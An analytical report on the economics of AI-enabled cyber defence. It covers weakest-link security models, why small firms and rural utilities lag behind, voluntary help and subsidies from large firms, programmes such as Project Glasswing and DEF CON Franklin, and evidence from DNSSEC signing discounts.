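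Fixed costs can keep a firm from buying a tool that would do a lot of good. In one version of the five-organisation example, the small firm pays 0.1 per unit of effort, like the large firms, but gains only 0.2 if the system stays safe. Suppose an AI tool halves the cost of effort for a fixed price of 0.1. A large firm whose security depended only on its own effort would gain 0.13 from the tool, which is more than the price, so it would buy it. The small firm would gain only 0.05 and would not buy it, although the tool would raise its chosen level of security from 0.50 to 0.75.

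In the weakest-link case, the small firm's decision not to buy the tool keeps security at 0.50 for everyone. The tool would then save each large firm only 0.03, so the large firms don't buy it either. If the small firm had the tool, security would rise to 0.75 for all five firms, and the group would gain 0.77 before paying the price of 0.1. That gain is more than seven times the price, but the small firm, which is the only one that needs to buy the tool, would gain only half the price.

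Wendy Nather uses the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organisation can't protect itself properly. A fixed cost creates a similar line, and an organisation just below it buys none of the tool, rather than slightly less than an organisation just above it. The line depends on what the organisation has at stake as well as on its income, since the small firm in the example could double its revenue and still have no reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

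The cost of running a model, by contrast, grows with the amount of code and activity to check. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a check that costs $400 with a small model would cost around $10,000 with Mythos. They compare heavy reliance on such models to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. The marketing firm has little to check, so the running cost may be manageable. A hospital with many connected systems and a tight budget is in a worse position, despite being far bigger.

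Cheaper models can do some of the same work. Niels Provos, a security researcher, reproduced some of Mythos's findings with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on general sale. To do this, he built a harness, which is software that lets a model run code, open files and keep a record of what it has tried. The security company Aisle says it has matched or beaten Mythos in some open-source programs with widely available models, though it has a commercial interest in the claim. A harness can therefore partly make up for lacking the permission or money to use a stronger model. But somebody has to build the harness, or at least choose one and connect it to the organisation's systems, and organisations with little money usually have few staff who can do this.

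### Who acts on what the model finds?

When a model searches for flaws, somebody has to decide which of its findings matter. If a scan flags 200 possible flaws and each takes two hours to check, the work would take a full-time specialist ten weeks, and a technician who can spare ten hours a week would need 40. Aspen Digital warns that any programme that gives defenders models without the capacity to check the findings "delivers noise without signal". It says many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research and no basis for judging a model's output.

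Small organisations can avoid part of this problem because most of them don't write the software they run. If Mythos found a flaw in the marketing firm's email program, the firm would have to wait for the maker to patch it. If the maker belongs to Glasswing, the firm benefits without being a member. Small organisations still have to install updates, remove old accounts, check their settings and notice intruders. A cheaper model could help with most of this, but someone has to read its warnings and act on them.

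Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that badly need AI-enabled defence but are poorly placed to use it. They contrast these organisations with Glasswing's launch partners, which are at the leading edge. Their examples are hospitals, utilities and port authorities, many of which run critical systems on old equipment. These organisations compete for security specialists with banks that can pay more. Even if they raised salaries, training enough people could take years. Ee and Kraprayoon also doubt the market will solve the problem soon, because security vendors see little profit in a small group of customers with very different needs.

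Staff in these organisations need more than computer skills. A regulated hospital, for example, has to supervise a new tool and fit it into its work without interrupting care, which takes staff who know which machines can be restarted during the day and which are keeping patients alive. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that installing every patch is disruptive and often unnecessary at hospitals and utilities, because they run day and night. These organisations need help deciding which flaws to fix and how to protect systems they can't take offline, which a model that is excellent at finding flaws doesn't automatically provide.

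American state governments, which help to protect many of these services, report the same shortages. They said they needed more money, federal support and staff to protect water, energy and health care (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). The association of state chief information officers produced the underlying report with GDIT, a contractor that sells technology services to governments. Both would benefit from bigger budgets, so the report is better evidence of what officials want than of how large the shortage is.

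*What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that American community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulators to set standards for the added risk. Outsourcing partly solves the problem for small banks, because a vendor with 500 client banks can spread the fixed cost of a team that none of them could afford alone. But each bank's protection is then only as good as its vendor's, and the bank may have no one who can judge it. Outsourcing also brings back the risk of many banks depending on the same supplier.

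A large organisation such as a bank can have an AI model, money and a skilled team and still take weeks to install a patch. The ESRB notes that financial institutions must follow set procedures for testing and approving changes, that they depend on vendors who may be slow to adopt AI, and that many still run systems designed with little thought for security. The procedures slow patching, but they exist for good reason, since a rushed update can itself cause an outage.

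The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fix one fully has risen from 32 days to 43, which suggests that such delays are common. The increase doesn't show that AI made matters worse, because organisations may have had more flaws to deal with.

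### How large is the gap?

The closest available figures do not measure what share of hospitals, small banks or suppliers have AI-enabled defence.

More than 90% of the euro-area banks that the ECB supervises use AI, and 85% use generative AI, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers counts towards these figures, whether or not it has ever used AI to check its systems for flaws. A bank can easily use AI and still have poor security. If the 90% and the 92% with deficiencies are shares of the same group of banks, at least 82% of that group use AI and have deficiencies.

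Membership of the access programmes is a better measure of who has the strongest tools, but it misses two large groups. Some defenders use models on general sale, perhaps with a good harness. Others have AI-enabled defence without knowing it, because their email provider or antivirus company uses AI to block attacks. The marketing firm could belong to this second group. Counting Glasswing members would class the firm as unprotected, and a survey probably would too, because whoever answered would be confident, wrongly, that the firm had not bought any AI security tools.

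The attack database that Wendelborn and colleagues used can't show whether organisations without AI-enabled defence suffer more than those with it. It covers publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or involved critical infrastructure. As they acknowledge, it leaves out many financially motivated ransomware attacks, and these are a large part of the threat to small firms. A broader inclusion rule from February 2023 may also explain some of the later rise in recorded attacks.

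The evidence on the gap is strongest for access to particular models, where there are dates and rough numbers. For money and staff, the evidence is mainly sound economic reasoning and testimony from officials and experts, who agree on the direction of the gap but have not measured its size.

### Does wider access help the weak or the strong?

One view is that wider access makes AI-enabled defence more equal. Only a few dozen organisations used to have access to the best models, and a more restricted version of the current one is now on general sale. Prices fall, open-weight models follow within months, and a technician with no security training can ask questions in ordinary language. The AI Security Institute used frontier models to confirm errors in the settings of its own cloud systems at fairly low cost. Wrong settings are also a common weakness at small firms, and checking them requires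 no access to source code. However, the institute is one of the most capable users of AI in the world, so the low cost is encouraging, but its success gives less reason to expect that small firms could do the same.

Aspen Digital adds that defenders have advantages too, including legitimate access to their systems, a great deal of computing power and far more people than attackers have. But it concedes that none of these protects an organisation without operators who know what to do.

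The opposing view is that access mainly helps organisations that are already capable. Aldasoro and colleagues lean this way, suggesting that AI tools work best when an organisation also has its own expertise. They cite a study by Rishabh, Mihet and Jang-Jaccard, an earlier version of which is *Cyberrisk and AI Firms* (Mihet, Jang-Jaccard and Rishabh, 2025). The study used patents and business descriptions to identify American public companies that work intensively with AI. Cyber threats usually reduce a company's innovation, but among these companies the effect disappeared. Companies that both developed and used AI had the strongest protection for their innovation and finances, while those that only used it gained no such resilience.

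That result supports a narrower claim than the one in dispute. The study covers AI of every kind, so a company that uses AI to design drugs may count as much as one that uses it to catch intruders. It measures how well innovation and finances hold up under cyber risk, and a firm can do well on both while suffering many break-ins. Companies that invent AI also tend to employ many good engineers, who might have protected them anyway. Every company in the sample is public, so even the weaker ones are much larger than a typical small supplier. If a listed company gets no benefit from merely buying AI, the study still doesn't show whether a marketing firm would do worse, or better because it needs only simple protection.

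The disagreement is about whether AI multiplies the work of skilled staff or replaces it. If AI doubles what each security worker can do, a bank with 200 specialists gains the equivalent of 200 more, while a firm with one quarter-time technician gains the equivalent of another quarter-time technician. Wider access then increases the gap between them. But if AI can do a specialist's whole job unaided, it gives the firm its first security department and adds little to what the bank can already do.

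At present the multiplying effect seems stronger for work that requires judgement about an organisation's own systems, such as searching private code or deciding whether to take a machine offline. The replacing effect is already visible in narrower jobs that a vendor can automate for all its customers, such as filtering malicious email. Wider access to the models will therefore probably help organisations with strong defences more, at least at first, although ordinary products that use the models could help those with weak defences. The main exceptions are mid-sized organisations that had good staff but no permission to use the models, such as a European software maker that Glasswing had passed over. General release probably helped these organisations most.

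A wider gap would also affect which firms attackers target. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, model attackers who weigh the bigger prize at a large firm against the lower chance of getting past its defences. If AI improves only large firms' defences, attackers have a lower chance of winning the same prize there, so small firms become relatively more attractive. In the ESRB's mildest hypothetical scenario, criminals also turn to smaller banks, non-bank lenders and crypto companies with weak security and easily moved money. Larger institutions cope fairly well in that scenario, and the ESRB attaches no probability to it.

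They might cope less well if the smaller firms were their suppliers. If a bank's better defences sent attackers to the marketing firm instead, the attack would move to a place the bank controls less, and the bank would have its own reason to care how the marketing firm protects itself.

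## When will large firms protect small ones voluntarily?

In a weakest-link case, a large firm gains nothing by protecting itself better than the least protected member of its group, but it may gain a lot by paying to protect that member. In 1990 the economist Simon Vicary extended Hirshleifer's theory by letting group members make transfers to one another. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote his conclusion that some of these transfers "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Their own examples come from public health, where a rich country that helps a poor one control AIDS also protects its own citizens.

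### A condition for voluntary help

Similarly, a bank could pay a security company to monitor its marketing firm's computers. Suppose that m small firms all limit security to the same level, and that a large firm can protect each of them at a cost of k per unit of effort. L stands for the large firm and S for a small one.

In Varian's model, a small firm stops adding effort where v_S·P′(x) = c_S. At that point, one more unit of effort from everybody would raise the probability of staying safe by about c_S/v_S, which is worth v_L·c_S/v_S to the large firm. To get that improvement, the large firm has to make one more unit of effort itself, at a cost of c_L, and deliver one to each small firm, at a total cost of m·k. It therefore has a reason to help if

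v_L·c_S/v_S > c_L + m·k.

In the five-organisation example, the left side is 0.5. If k is 0.1, the right side is 0.2, so the large firm benefits from helping. It keeps adding protection until security reaches 0.80, where the next unit is worth only 0.2 to it. The other large firms raise their effort to match, because 0.80 is below the 0.90 that each of them wants.

On its own, the small firm would have put in 0.69 units of effort. It now receives 1.61 units from the donor, so it puts in none itself, and the donor has to supply the full amount.

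| | Nobody helps | One large firm helps |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Payoff of the donor | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Payoff of each other large firm | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Payoff of the small firm | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Group's net benefit | 1.88 | 3.20 |

The group's net benefit is higher than the optimum of 2.56 in the original example, because the donor can protect the small firm for a fifth of what the small firm would pay. But the donor gains the least from the improvement, 0.05, while each large firm that gives nothing gains 0.21.

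If k is 0.5, the right side of the condition rises to 0.6 and nobody helps. The same happens if k stays at 0.1 but the group has five small firms instead of one. A bank may therefore protect its only marketing firm but not its fifty suppliers, even if each one would be cheap to help.

The condition is also too loose, because it assumes that the small firm keeps up its own effort. If the small firm stops paying, the donor in this example gains only if m·k is below about 0.13. With two small firms and k at 0.1, the donor would lose by paying for all their protection, but it would gain if each firm kept paying for its first 0.69 units and the donor paid for the rest. Both small firms would accept that offer if the alternative were no help. A bank could offer in a contract to pay for monitoring as long as the marketing firm keeps its part-time technician.

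Without a term like that, small gifts may not improve security. If the donor supplies 0.3 units, the small firm cuts its own effort by 0.3 and security stays at 0.50. A free password manager, for example, may only replace one the firm had planned to buy.

### Who goes first?

Any of the four large firms could be the donor, but each would prefer that another did it. Suppose each has to choose between giving full help and none, without consulting the others. If they all follow the same strategy, each helps with a probability of only about 8%, and there is a 71% chance that nobody helps. In the best-shot example, where the large firms faced a similar choice, the chance that nobody acted was 16%. The chance is much higher here because the donor gains little by acting, while the others gain a lot from its help.

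The four large firms would do better to split the cost of protecting one small firm, which would leave each with 0.62. They could also protect five small firms at k = 0.1, but each would then end up with 0.44, hardly more than the 0.43 it gets if nobody helps. Someone would have to organise this and collect the money, which could easily cost more than the gain.

The small firm may also delay buying protection in the hope of help, because its payoff is 0.80 if a donor protects it and 0.15 if it protects itself, and everyone is less safe while it waits.

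### Money, tools or a discount?

In Varian's model, giving a small firm cash does not change its effort, because the firm compares what safety is worth to it with what protection costs, and the cash changes neither. In Vicary's model, cash can increase protection because people have limited incomes and buy more protection as they become richer. Each model can be right about different organisations. A rural hospital has a great deal at stake and may lack the money for protection, so cash could help it. The marketing firm spends little on security because most of the loss from a break-in would fall on the bank, so it might reasonably use a cash gift to hire another designer.

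In 2002, Vicary and Todd Sandler compared cash with help in kind and found that cash can leave both donor and recipient better off when they are equally good at producing protection. Other theorists had concluded that the form of the gift makes no difference.

Lei and colleagues studied this question in an experiment with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The students played 30 rounds in fixed pairs, and in each round a rich player and a poor player shared 10 units of laboratory money. The split was 6.25 to 3.75 in some pairs and 8.25 to 1.75 in others. Players could first give money to their partner, and then divided what they had between their own consumption and a contribution to a shared good. The smaller contribution in the pair determined how much both players benefited from the good.

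In the more unequal pairs, the rich player can have a strong selfish reason to give. Without gifts, the poor player would contribute only 1 unit, and the rich player's best choice would be to match it, for a payoff of 19. By giving away 3 of his 8.25 units, the rich player could raise both contributions to 3 and his own payoff to 27. The poor player's payoff would rise from 9 to 25.

The students came fairly close to these theoretical figures. In the last 20 rounds, the very unequal pairs reached an average shared level of 2.77 with gifts in kind. With cash they reached only 2.46, because recipients spent some of it on themselves. In the less unequal pairs, cash did better, with an average of 2.42 compared with 2.20 for gifts in kind. There the two players had to combine their contributions to the poor player's side, and their amounts were mismatched more often with gifts in kind.

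When Lei and colleagues let donors choose, those in the very unequal pairs gave in kind 264 times and in cash 34 times. Donors in the less unequal pairs also preferred to give in kind, by 212 to 67, although cash would have served them better. The researchers suggest that donors wanted control over how the recipient used the gift. A bank and its marketing firm are more like the very unequal pairs, so the experiment supports sending tools or labour instead of money. But the students could deliver a contribution by clicking a button, while a security tool from the bank needs somebody at the marketing firm to run it.

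A third possibility is to make protection cheaper for the small firm. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one member's costs benefits everyone, in a model where the members don't know one another's costs. In the five-organisation example, suppose a donor halves the small firm's unit cost to 0.25, perhaps by training its technician. The small firm then chooses security of 0.75. It spends as much as before but gets twice the effort. Each large firm gains 0.18 before the cost of the training, so any one of them would pay up to that amount for it. Unlike free protection, the training gives the small firm no reason to stop paying for its own security.

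### What makes help cheap or expensive to deliver?

AI lowers k for work that a donor can do remotely and repeat for many recipients. A model can sort security alerts for a thousand small firms, check their settings or explain warnings in plain language, and each additional firm costs little more than the computing it uses. A standard design can have a similar effect without AI. *Local water utilities are under cyber attack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an American water association and a group of security experts are developing a package of protections that utilities can copy.

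AI helps much less with work that needs a person on site. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes utilities that run 30-year-old industrial controllers whose makers no longer exist. A scan that is harmless on an office network can permanently disable such a controller. Sometimes the right advice is to disconnect equipment that the utility can't afford to protect, and an engineer who knows the plant has to figure out what will stop working as a result. Josh Corman, who designed the project that Ellis writes about, says that most of the fixes for cyber threats come from engineering.

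Whether a large firm helps can depend on how much of the work is remote. Suppose k is 0.5, with 0.4 for remote analysis and 0.1 for work on site. If AI cuts the cost of the remote part by 90%, k falls to 0.14. A large firm would then help one small firm that kept up its own spending, and if it had to pay for everything, it would come close to breaking even. If remote analysis were instead 0.1 and on-site work 0.4, k would fall only to 0.41, and the large firm would not help whether or not the small firm kept up its own spending. The marketing firm, which uses ordinary office software, is probably closer to the first case, and a water utility to the second.

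### Leaving the weak behind

A large firm can also protect itself from a weak partner instead of helping it. Brooks points out that wartime convoys, a standard example of the weakest-link case, did not always wait for the slowest ship and left behind ships with engine trouble. The *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because it could outrun the submarines.

In the five-organisation example, a large firm that helps the small one gets a payoff of 0.48. If it could cut itself off completely from the small firm instead, it would get 0.67 minus the cost of the barrier, so it would choose the barrier if that cost less than 0.19. The small firm would then get no help from it, and the other large firms would remain exposed. Replacing a small supplier has much the same effect, and the rejected supplier may go on to serve a company that checks less carefully.

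If the bank isolates the marketing firm, it has to pay for the barrier and also loses the firm's work, because the firm can't do the job it was hired for without customer data. Large firms are most likely to help voluntarily when the small firm is hard to replace and the work requires a close connection.

### What have companies given?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest programme in money terms. At its launch in April 2026, the company promised up to $100 million in credits for running its models. It also donated $4 million to help open-source maintainers. According to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), $2.5 million of that went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which support the security of open-source projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, through which the $2.5 million passed.

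The credits are worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, and supplying them probably costs it less. The credit figure is also a maximum, so the final amount could be far lower.

The split between credits and donations matters because progress now depends, as Anthropic itself says, on how fast people can verify, report and patch flaws. Credits mostly make it cheaper to find more flaws, while donations can pay somebody to read the reports. Divided equally among the roughly 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned by May, the $4 million in donations would give each project $4,000, or perhaps a week of a good programmer's time. The foundations can do better by concentrating the money on the projects in most trouble, but it's still a small sum for the amount of work that the scans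 created.

The programme's early discoveries were impressive. Within about a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These counts don't show how many break-ins the programme prevented, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows which of the flaws attackers would have found.

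In February 2026, OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for cyber defence, with priority for open-source software and critical infrastructure. Microsoft's June 2024 programme for rural American hospitals is aimed more directly at weak organisations. Microsoft offered independent rural hospitals free assessments and training, and discounts of up to 75% on security products. It also gave some larger rural hospitals its most advanced security products for a year at no extra cost.

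In the model, Microsoft's discount lowers c_S, so a hospital still has a reason to spend its own money. However, an assessment only identifies problems, and the discount doesn't pay for anyone to fix them. The time limit is another weakness, because a hospital that has been paying a quarter of the normal price faces a fourfold increase when the discount ends.

In the weakest-link example, security falls from 0.80 back to 0.50 if the donor withdraws and the small firm resumes its old spending. It falls below 0.50 if the small firm let its technician go while receiving help. Temporary help can have a lasting effect in the tipping model, where each organisation wants to invest once enough others have done so. But a rural hospital that couldn't afford protection before the programme probably can't afford it afterwards.

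### From volunteers to paid monitoring for water utilities

DEF CON Franklin, a project associated with the annual DEF CON hacker conference, began with volunteers. Mimoso's *Jake Braun on DEF CON Franklin, Water Cybersecurity* describes it as a group of hackers who work inside utilities that lack resources. In August 2026, after Iran-linked attacks on American water systems, Franklin set up the Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System*, the centre helps small utilities improve their defences, identify attacks and limit the damage from break-ins.

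Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reports that DEF CON Franklin will go beyond volunteering and pay security firms to provide free monitoring and protection to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. Paying firms makes sense because volunteers can fix a bad setting in their spare time but can't easily watch a network every night for years.

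By 23 November, utilities in 26 states had signed up, but the programme is smaller than that number suggests. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted the centre. The country has 50,000 community water systems, and over 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. One hundred is about 0.2% of those 45,000 or more small systems. At 100 every three and a half months, the centre would need more than a century to hear from them all. The pace should increase after the programme's first few months, but it would have to increase enormously to reach them all in a reasonable time.

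A utility that contacts the centre may not sign up, and one that signs up still has to install the monitoring and respond to its warnings. The title of *How hackers are saving America's water from cyberattacks*, by Feltman, Mwangi and colleagues, implies that attacks are being prevented, but the figures from November count contacts and sign-ups. The utilities that come forward may also be better organised than those that don't. If the centre ever has more applicants than it can serve, it could choose the order by lottery and compare break-ins at the utilities it has reached with break-ins at those still waiting. Serious attacks are rare, so even then it might need hundreds of utilities and several years to see a difference.

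Large firms seldom have a self-interested reason to protect small water utilities, because an attack on one town's pumps usually harms only that town. In the condition for helping, v_L is therefore close to zero, and large firms won't help even if k is very low. Exceptions include a factory that depends on the local supply. A hospital also depends on it, but a rural hospital can seldom afford somebody else's security.

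Help for these utilities therefore has to come from people who care about the town, or from taxpayers. DEF CON Franklin is looking for philanthropic grants, but Geller reports that its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in. This view fits the numbers, and it is more persuasive coming from someone who runs a voluntary programme and so has a strong incentive to say that the programme can do the job.

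Volunteers can do more when they produce something that many organisations can use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, is running the 100-day project that Ellis describes, which ends on 10 December 2026. About 100 people joined its opening call, and it asks volunteers for one or two hours a week. If all 100 gave two hours a week for the full 14 weeks, they would contribute 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work by one person. Divided among thousands of utilities, that would be very little for each. But the project plans to publish guidance for small operators, including what to ask their vendors and insurers, and one good guide can serve all of them, although an engineer still has to carry out the advice at each site.

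### Reputation, sales and lock-in

Donors often have reasons to help besides the recipient's effect on their own security. A company may want good publicity, a better relationship with regulators, or future customers. These benefits offset part of the cost of helping. Suppose a large firm expects each unit of protection it gives away to bring in 0.08 in later sales and goodwill. If the cost per unit, k, is 0.1, the net cost is only 0.02. The firm will then help five small firms under the same conditions in which it would otherwise have helped one.

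A commercial motive can thus give a programme much wider reach than self-protection would. It can also lead a company to donate credits for its own models, which can't pay for a rival's models or for a maintainer's time. A hospital that builds its defences around one supplier's products may find it expensive to switch when the discount ends. Economists call this lock-in, and it lets the supplier recover the cost of the gift through higher prices later.

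Some gifts carry less of this risk. The foundations that received Anthropic's $4 million can spend it on people. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, published the specification for a system like the one it uses to test its own software, so that other defenders can build one. Anthropic also offers qualifying customers the instructions and software that its partners used with Mythos Preview. These could save a security team weeks of work, though Anthropic designed them for its own models.

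Anthropic also has a direct interest in the security of open-source software. The projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. In this respect it resembles the large firm in the best-shot case, which repairs a shared program for its own benefit and thereby protects everyone else who uses it.

### Why help goes to central organisations

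Companies tend to help organisations that are already important, partly because a well-known partner attracts more publicity than a refrigeration contractor. There is also a good economic argument for doing so in best-shot cases.

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) gives an example with two people who each have an income of 8 and care equally about a shared good. Only the larger contribution counts. If the first person contributes, she gives 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32 for contributing nothing. If she instead gives him half her income before either contributes, he has 12 and she has 4, and he becomes the only one who will contribute. He contributes 6, which raises her payoff to 24 and his to 36.

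She gains only if she would otherwise have had to do the work herself. If he would have done it anyway, she would have got 32 without giving him anything. Cornes and Hartley also assume that people contribute more as they become richer, which may not hold for a company that already has plenty of money. Still, the example shows why resources in a best-shot case may do more good when one party holds them, even if that party already has the most.

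For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Fixing it once in the library was worth far more than helping any single company that uses wolfSSL, and nobody had to find those companies or ask them to apply for help.

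Choosing recipients by their importance works badly for installing the patch, because a donor may not know which small organisations are slow to update. The bank has a list of its suppliers, so it is better placed than an AI company to notice that the marketing firm is months behind on updates. It also has more to lose if the firm stays behind.

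## When do subsidies to weaker organisations raise everyone's security?

In a weakest-link case, a subsidy helps everyone only if it reaches the organisation that limits the group's security. In the five-organisation example, this is the small firm, which pays 0.5 per unit of effort while each large firm pays 0.1. If a government made protection free for the four large firms, they would still match the small firm's 0.69 units, and security would stay at 0.50.

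Spreading the money evenly wastes most of it. If the government pays 0.1 towards every unit that anyone buys, the small firm's cost per unit falls to 0.4, security rises to 0.60 and the government spends 0.46 in total. If it spends the same amount on the small firm alone, it can pay about 0.29 per unit, and security rises to 0.79.

### A subsidy that pays for itself

The group can fund the subsidy itself. Varian shows that the optimum depends on the average unit cost, which is 0.18 here. He doesn't propose a transfer, but one that brings every firm's unit cost to that average follows from his result. Each large firm pays 0.08 per unit of its own effort, and the small firm receives 0.32 per unit. The four charges add up to 0.32, so the budget balances when all five firms make the same effort.

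Every organisation now wants 1.71 units of effort, and security can reach 0.82. But about 40% of the subsidy pays for the 0.69 units that the small firm would have bought anyway. Subsidising only the effort above 0.69 units cuts the total subsidy from 0.55 to 0.33 and still gives the small firm a reason to buy the full 1.71.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy on all effort | Subsidy on extra effort only |
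|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Payoff of each large firm | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Payoff of the small firm | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Group's net benefit | 1.88 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

"Highest cost" here means the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If the small firm pays only 0.1 per unit but gains only 0.2 from a safe system, like the bank's marketing firm, it needs a subsidy of 0.076 per unit to reach the optimum of 0.88. The large firms can fund this by paying 0.019 each.

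The large firms' support for the scheme is fragile. In a group of three large firms and two small ones, the average cost is 0.26. Equalising costs raises security to 0.74 and the group's net benefit from 1.60 to 1.95, but each large firm's payoff falls from 0.43 to 0.39, so they would refuse. They would gain slightly from a smaller subsidy of 0.10 per unit, but that would raise security only to 0.60. A government that wants the full improvement has to use taxes or let the small firms pay back part of their gain.

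Sometimes a group is better off excluding the small firm than subsidising it. On their own, the four large firms in the original example would have a combined net benefit of 2.68, which is more than all five get with the best subsidy. Subsidising the small firm therefore makes sense only if its work is worth at least 0.12 to the group. A bank might do better to stop sending its customer list to a marketing firm than to help the firm protect it.

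### What the scheme assumes

Whoever pays the subsidy must be able to observe the small firm's effort. If the firm could claim 1.71 units of effort while making only 0.69, its payoff would be 0.70 instead of 0.51, and security would fall back to 0.50. Invoices are easy to check, but they prove only that the firm bought something.

The payer must also know each organisation's costs, because any large firm that could pass as high-cost would collect money instead of paying it. To pay only for extra effort, the payer must know what the firm would have done without help, and a firm that expects a subsidy has a reason to cut its security spending before the scheme starts.

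Even with honest reporting, the group may not reach 0.82, because every common effort from 0 to 1.71 units is now an equilibrium. The students in the 1990 experiment had identical costs and still ended at a low one. Charging the large firms per unit makes coordination slightly harder, because it nearly doubles the price of their effort, and people coordinate better when effort costs less. A flat fee of 0.14 from each large firm would raise the same money without that drawback.

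### Rebates, compulsory patching or a tax on use

A subsidy can be more precise when it pays for one observable act, such as installing a patch. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models people who decide whether to use a program and whether to patch it. Every unpatched user increases the danger to the others, so the model is closer to total effort than to weakest link. The paper compares leaving the decision to users, requiring everyone to patch, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the program.

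| Type of software | Patching cost and security risk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | Both high | Rebate |
| Sold | Either one low | Leave users to decide |
| Free | Both low | Rebate |
| Free | All other combinations | Tax on use |

Compulsory patching is never the best policy. A user might gain 10 from a program, expect to lose 2 to attacks and add 4 to other people's losses, while patching would cost that user 15. Unpatched use then produces a net benefit of 4 for everyone combined (10 − 2 − 4). A rule requiring the user to patch or leave would destroy that benefit, because the user would leave rather than patch. If the harm to others were 12, unpatched use would do more harm than good, and a tax that drove the user away would be an improvement.

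A rebate suits a user with more at stake. Suppose a user gets 40 in value from the program, expects to lose 8 to attacks and adds 12 to others' losses. A patch that costs 15 would prevent both losses, saving 20 in total. Only 8 of that goes to the user, who won't install the patch without a rebate of at least 7.

The price of commercial software deters many people who barely value it, and they tend to be the ones who don't patch. Free software has no price to deter them, so in the model a tax does so instead. I think this is the weakest of the recommendations in practice, because nobody can collect a tax from everyone who runs PHP.

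AI probably moves commercial software towards the row where rebates work best. More discovered flaws mean more patches to install each year, and faster attacks make it riskier to skip one. But the 2006 model treats the software's quality as fixed. *Comments on Incentives To Adopt Improved Cybersecurity Practices* (August and Tunca, 2013) summarises later work in which makers can respond. There, a rebate can lead the maker to spend less on security because users are doing more of the work. This can still be the cheaper arrangement. Where attacks through flaws with no available patch are common, August and Tunca recommend rebates if patching is cheap and enforced standards if it is expensive.

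In Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca says vendors should spend the money on making patches reliable and easy to install. This reduces the burden of patching for every user, and nobody has to check rebate claims.

Another proposal, from *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity*, is to sell software at a discount if it updates automatically and charge extra for the right to delay patches. A bank that needs to test each patch would pay the premium, while a small firm would probably take the discount. As in the balanced transfer, stronger users would help fund protection for weaker ones. But a vendor would set these prices for profit. A later model, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, finds that the policy greatly reduces the number of unpatched users but can leave society worse off when automatic patching is cheap, partly because the vendor's pricing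 drives some customers away.

### What did discounts for signed domain names buy?

The best evidence on security subsidies comes from the domain name system, which turns a name such as a bank's web address into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker who forges that address can send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to domain records so that a visitor's network can detect a forgery. Registries, the organisations that run national domains, can see whether a name is signed, so they can reward signing without an inspection.

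A subsidy that is slightly too small may have almost no effect. Sweden's registry first offered registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, a 2.5% discount on signed names, and almost nothing changed. When it doubled the discount to 5% for names signed by the end of the year, the number of signed names rose from 4,000 to 172,000, as CircleID (2012) reported.

*DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) reports that 51% of Swedish and 52% of Dutch domain names were signed with DNSSEC by July 2017, compared with 0.8% in .com, which had no discount for signing. Very little of the discount money can therefore have gone to registrars who would have signed anyway. The discount was not the only difference, since the Dutch and Swedish registries had also spent years developing and promoting DNSSEC. But in the Netherlands, large operators had signed 63% of their names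 and small ones 9%, while .com had almost no such gap. This is consistent with an effect of the discount, because a few per cent off repays the cost of setting up DNSSEC only for a company with hundreds of thousands of names.

The discounts therefore went mostly to the stronger operators. Fourteen operators managed more than 80% of the signed Dutch names, and three managed the same share in Sweden. This was efficient for a total-effort goal, such as signing as many names as possible, but it would have been close to useless in a weakest-link case because the small operators hardly responded.

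Signing was widespread but often poorly maintained. Most large operators chose suitable algorithms and key lengths, which they could set once. But their signing keys were short enough that American government guidance called for replacing them every 90 days. Only 8% of the large Dutch operators' signed names met this guidance, compared with 39% of the small operators' names. In Sweden the figures were 6% and 43%. Most of the names that failed kept the same key throughout the study, which lasted over a year. The discount didn't require operators to replace keys, which is complicated and can take a site offline if done wrong.

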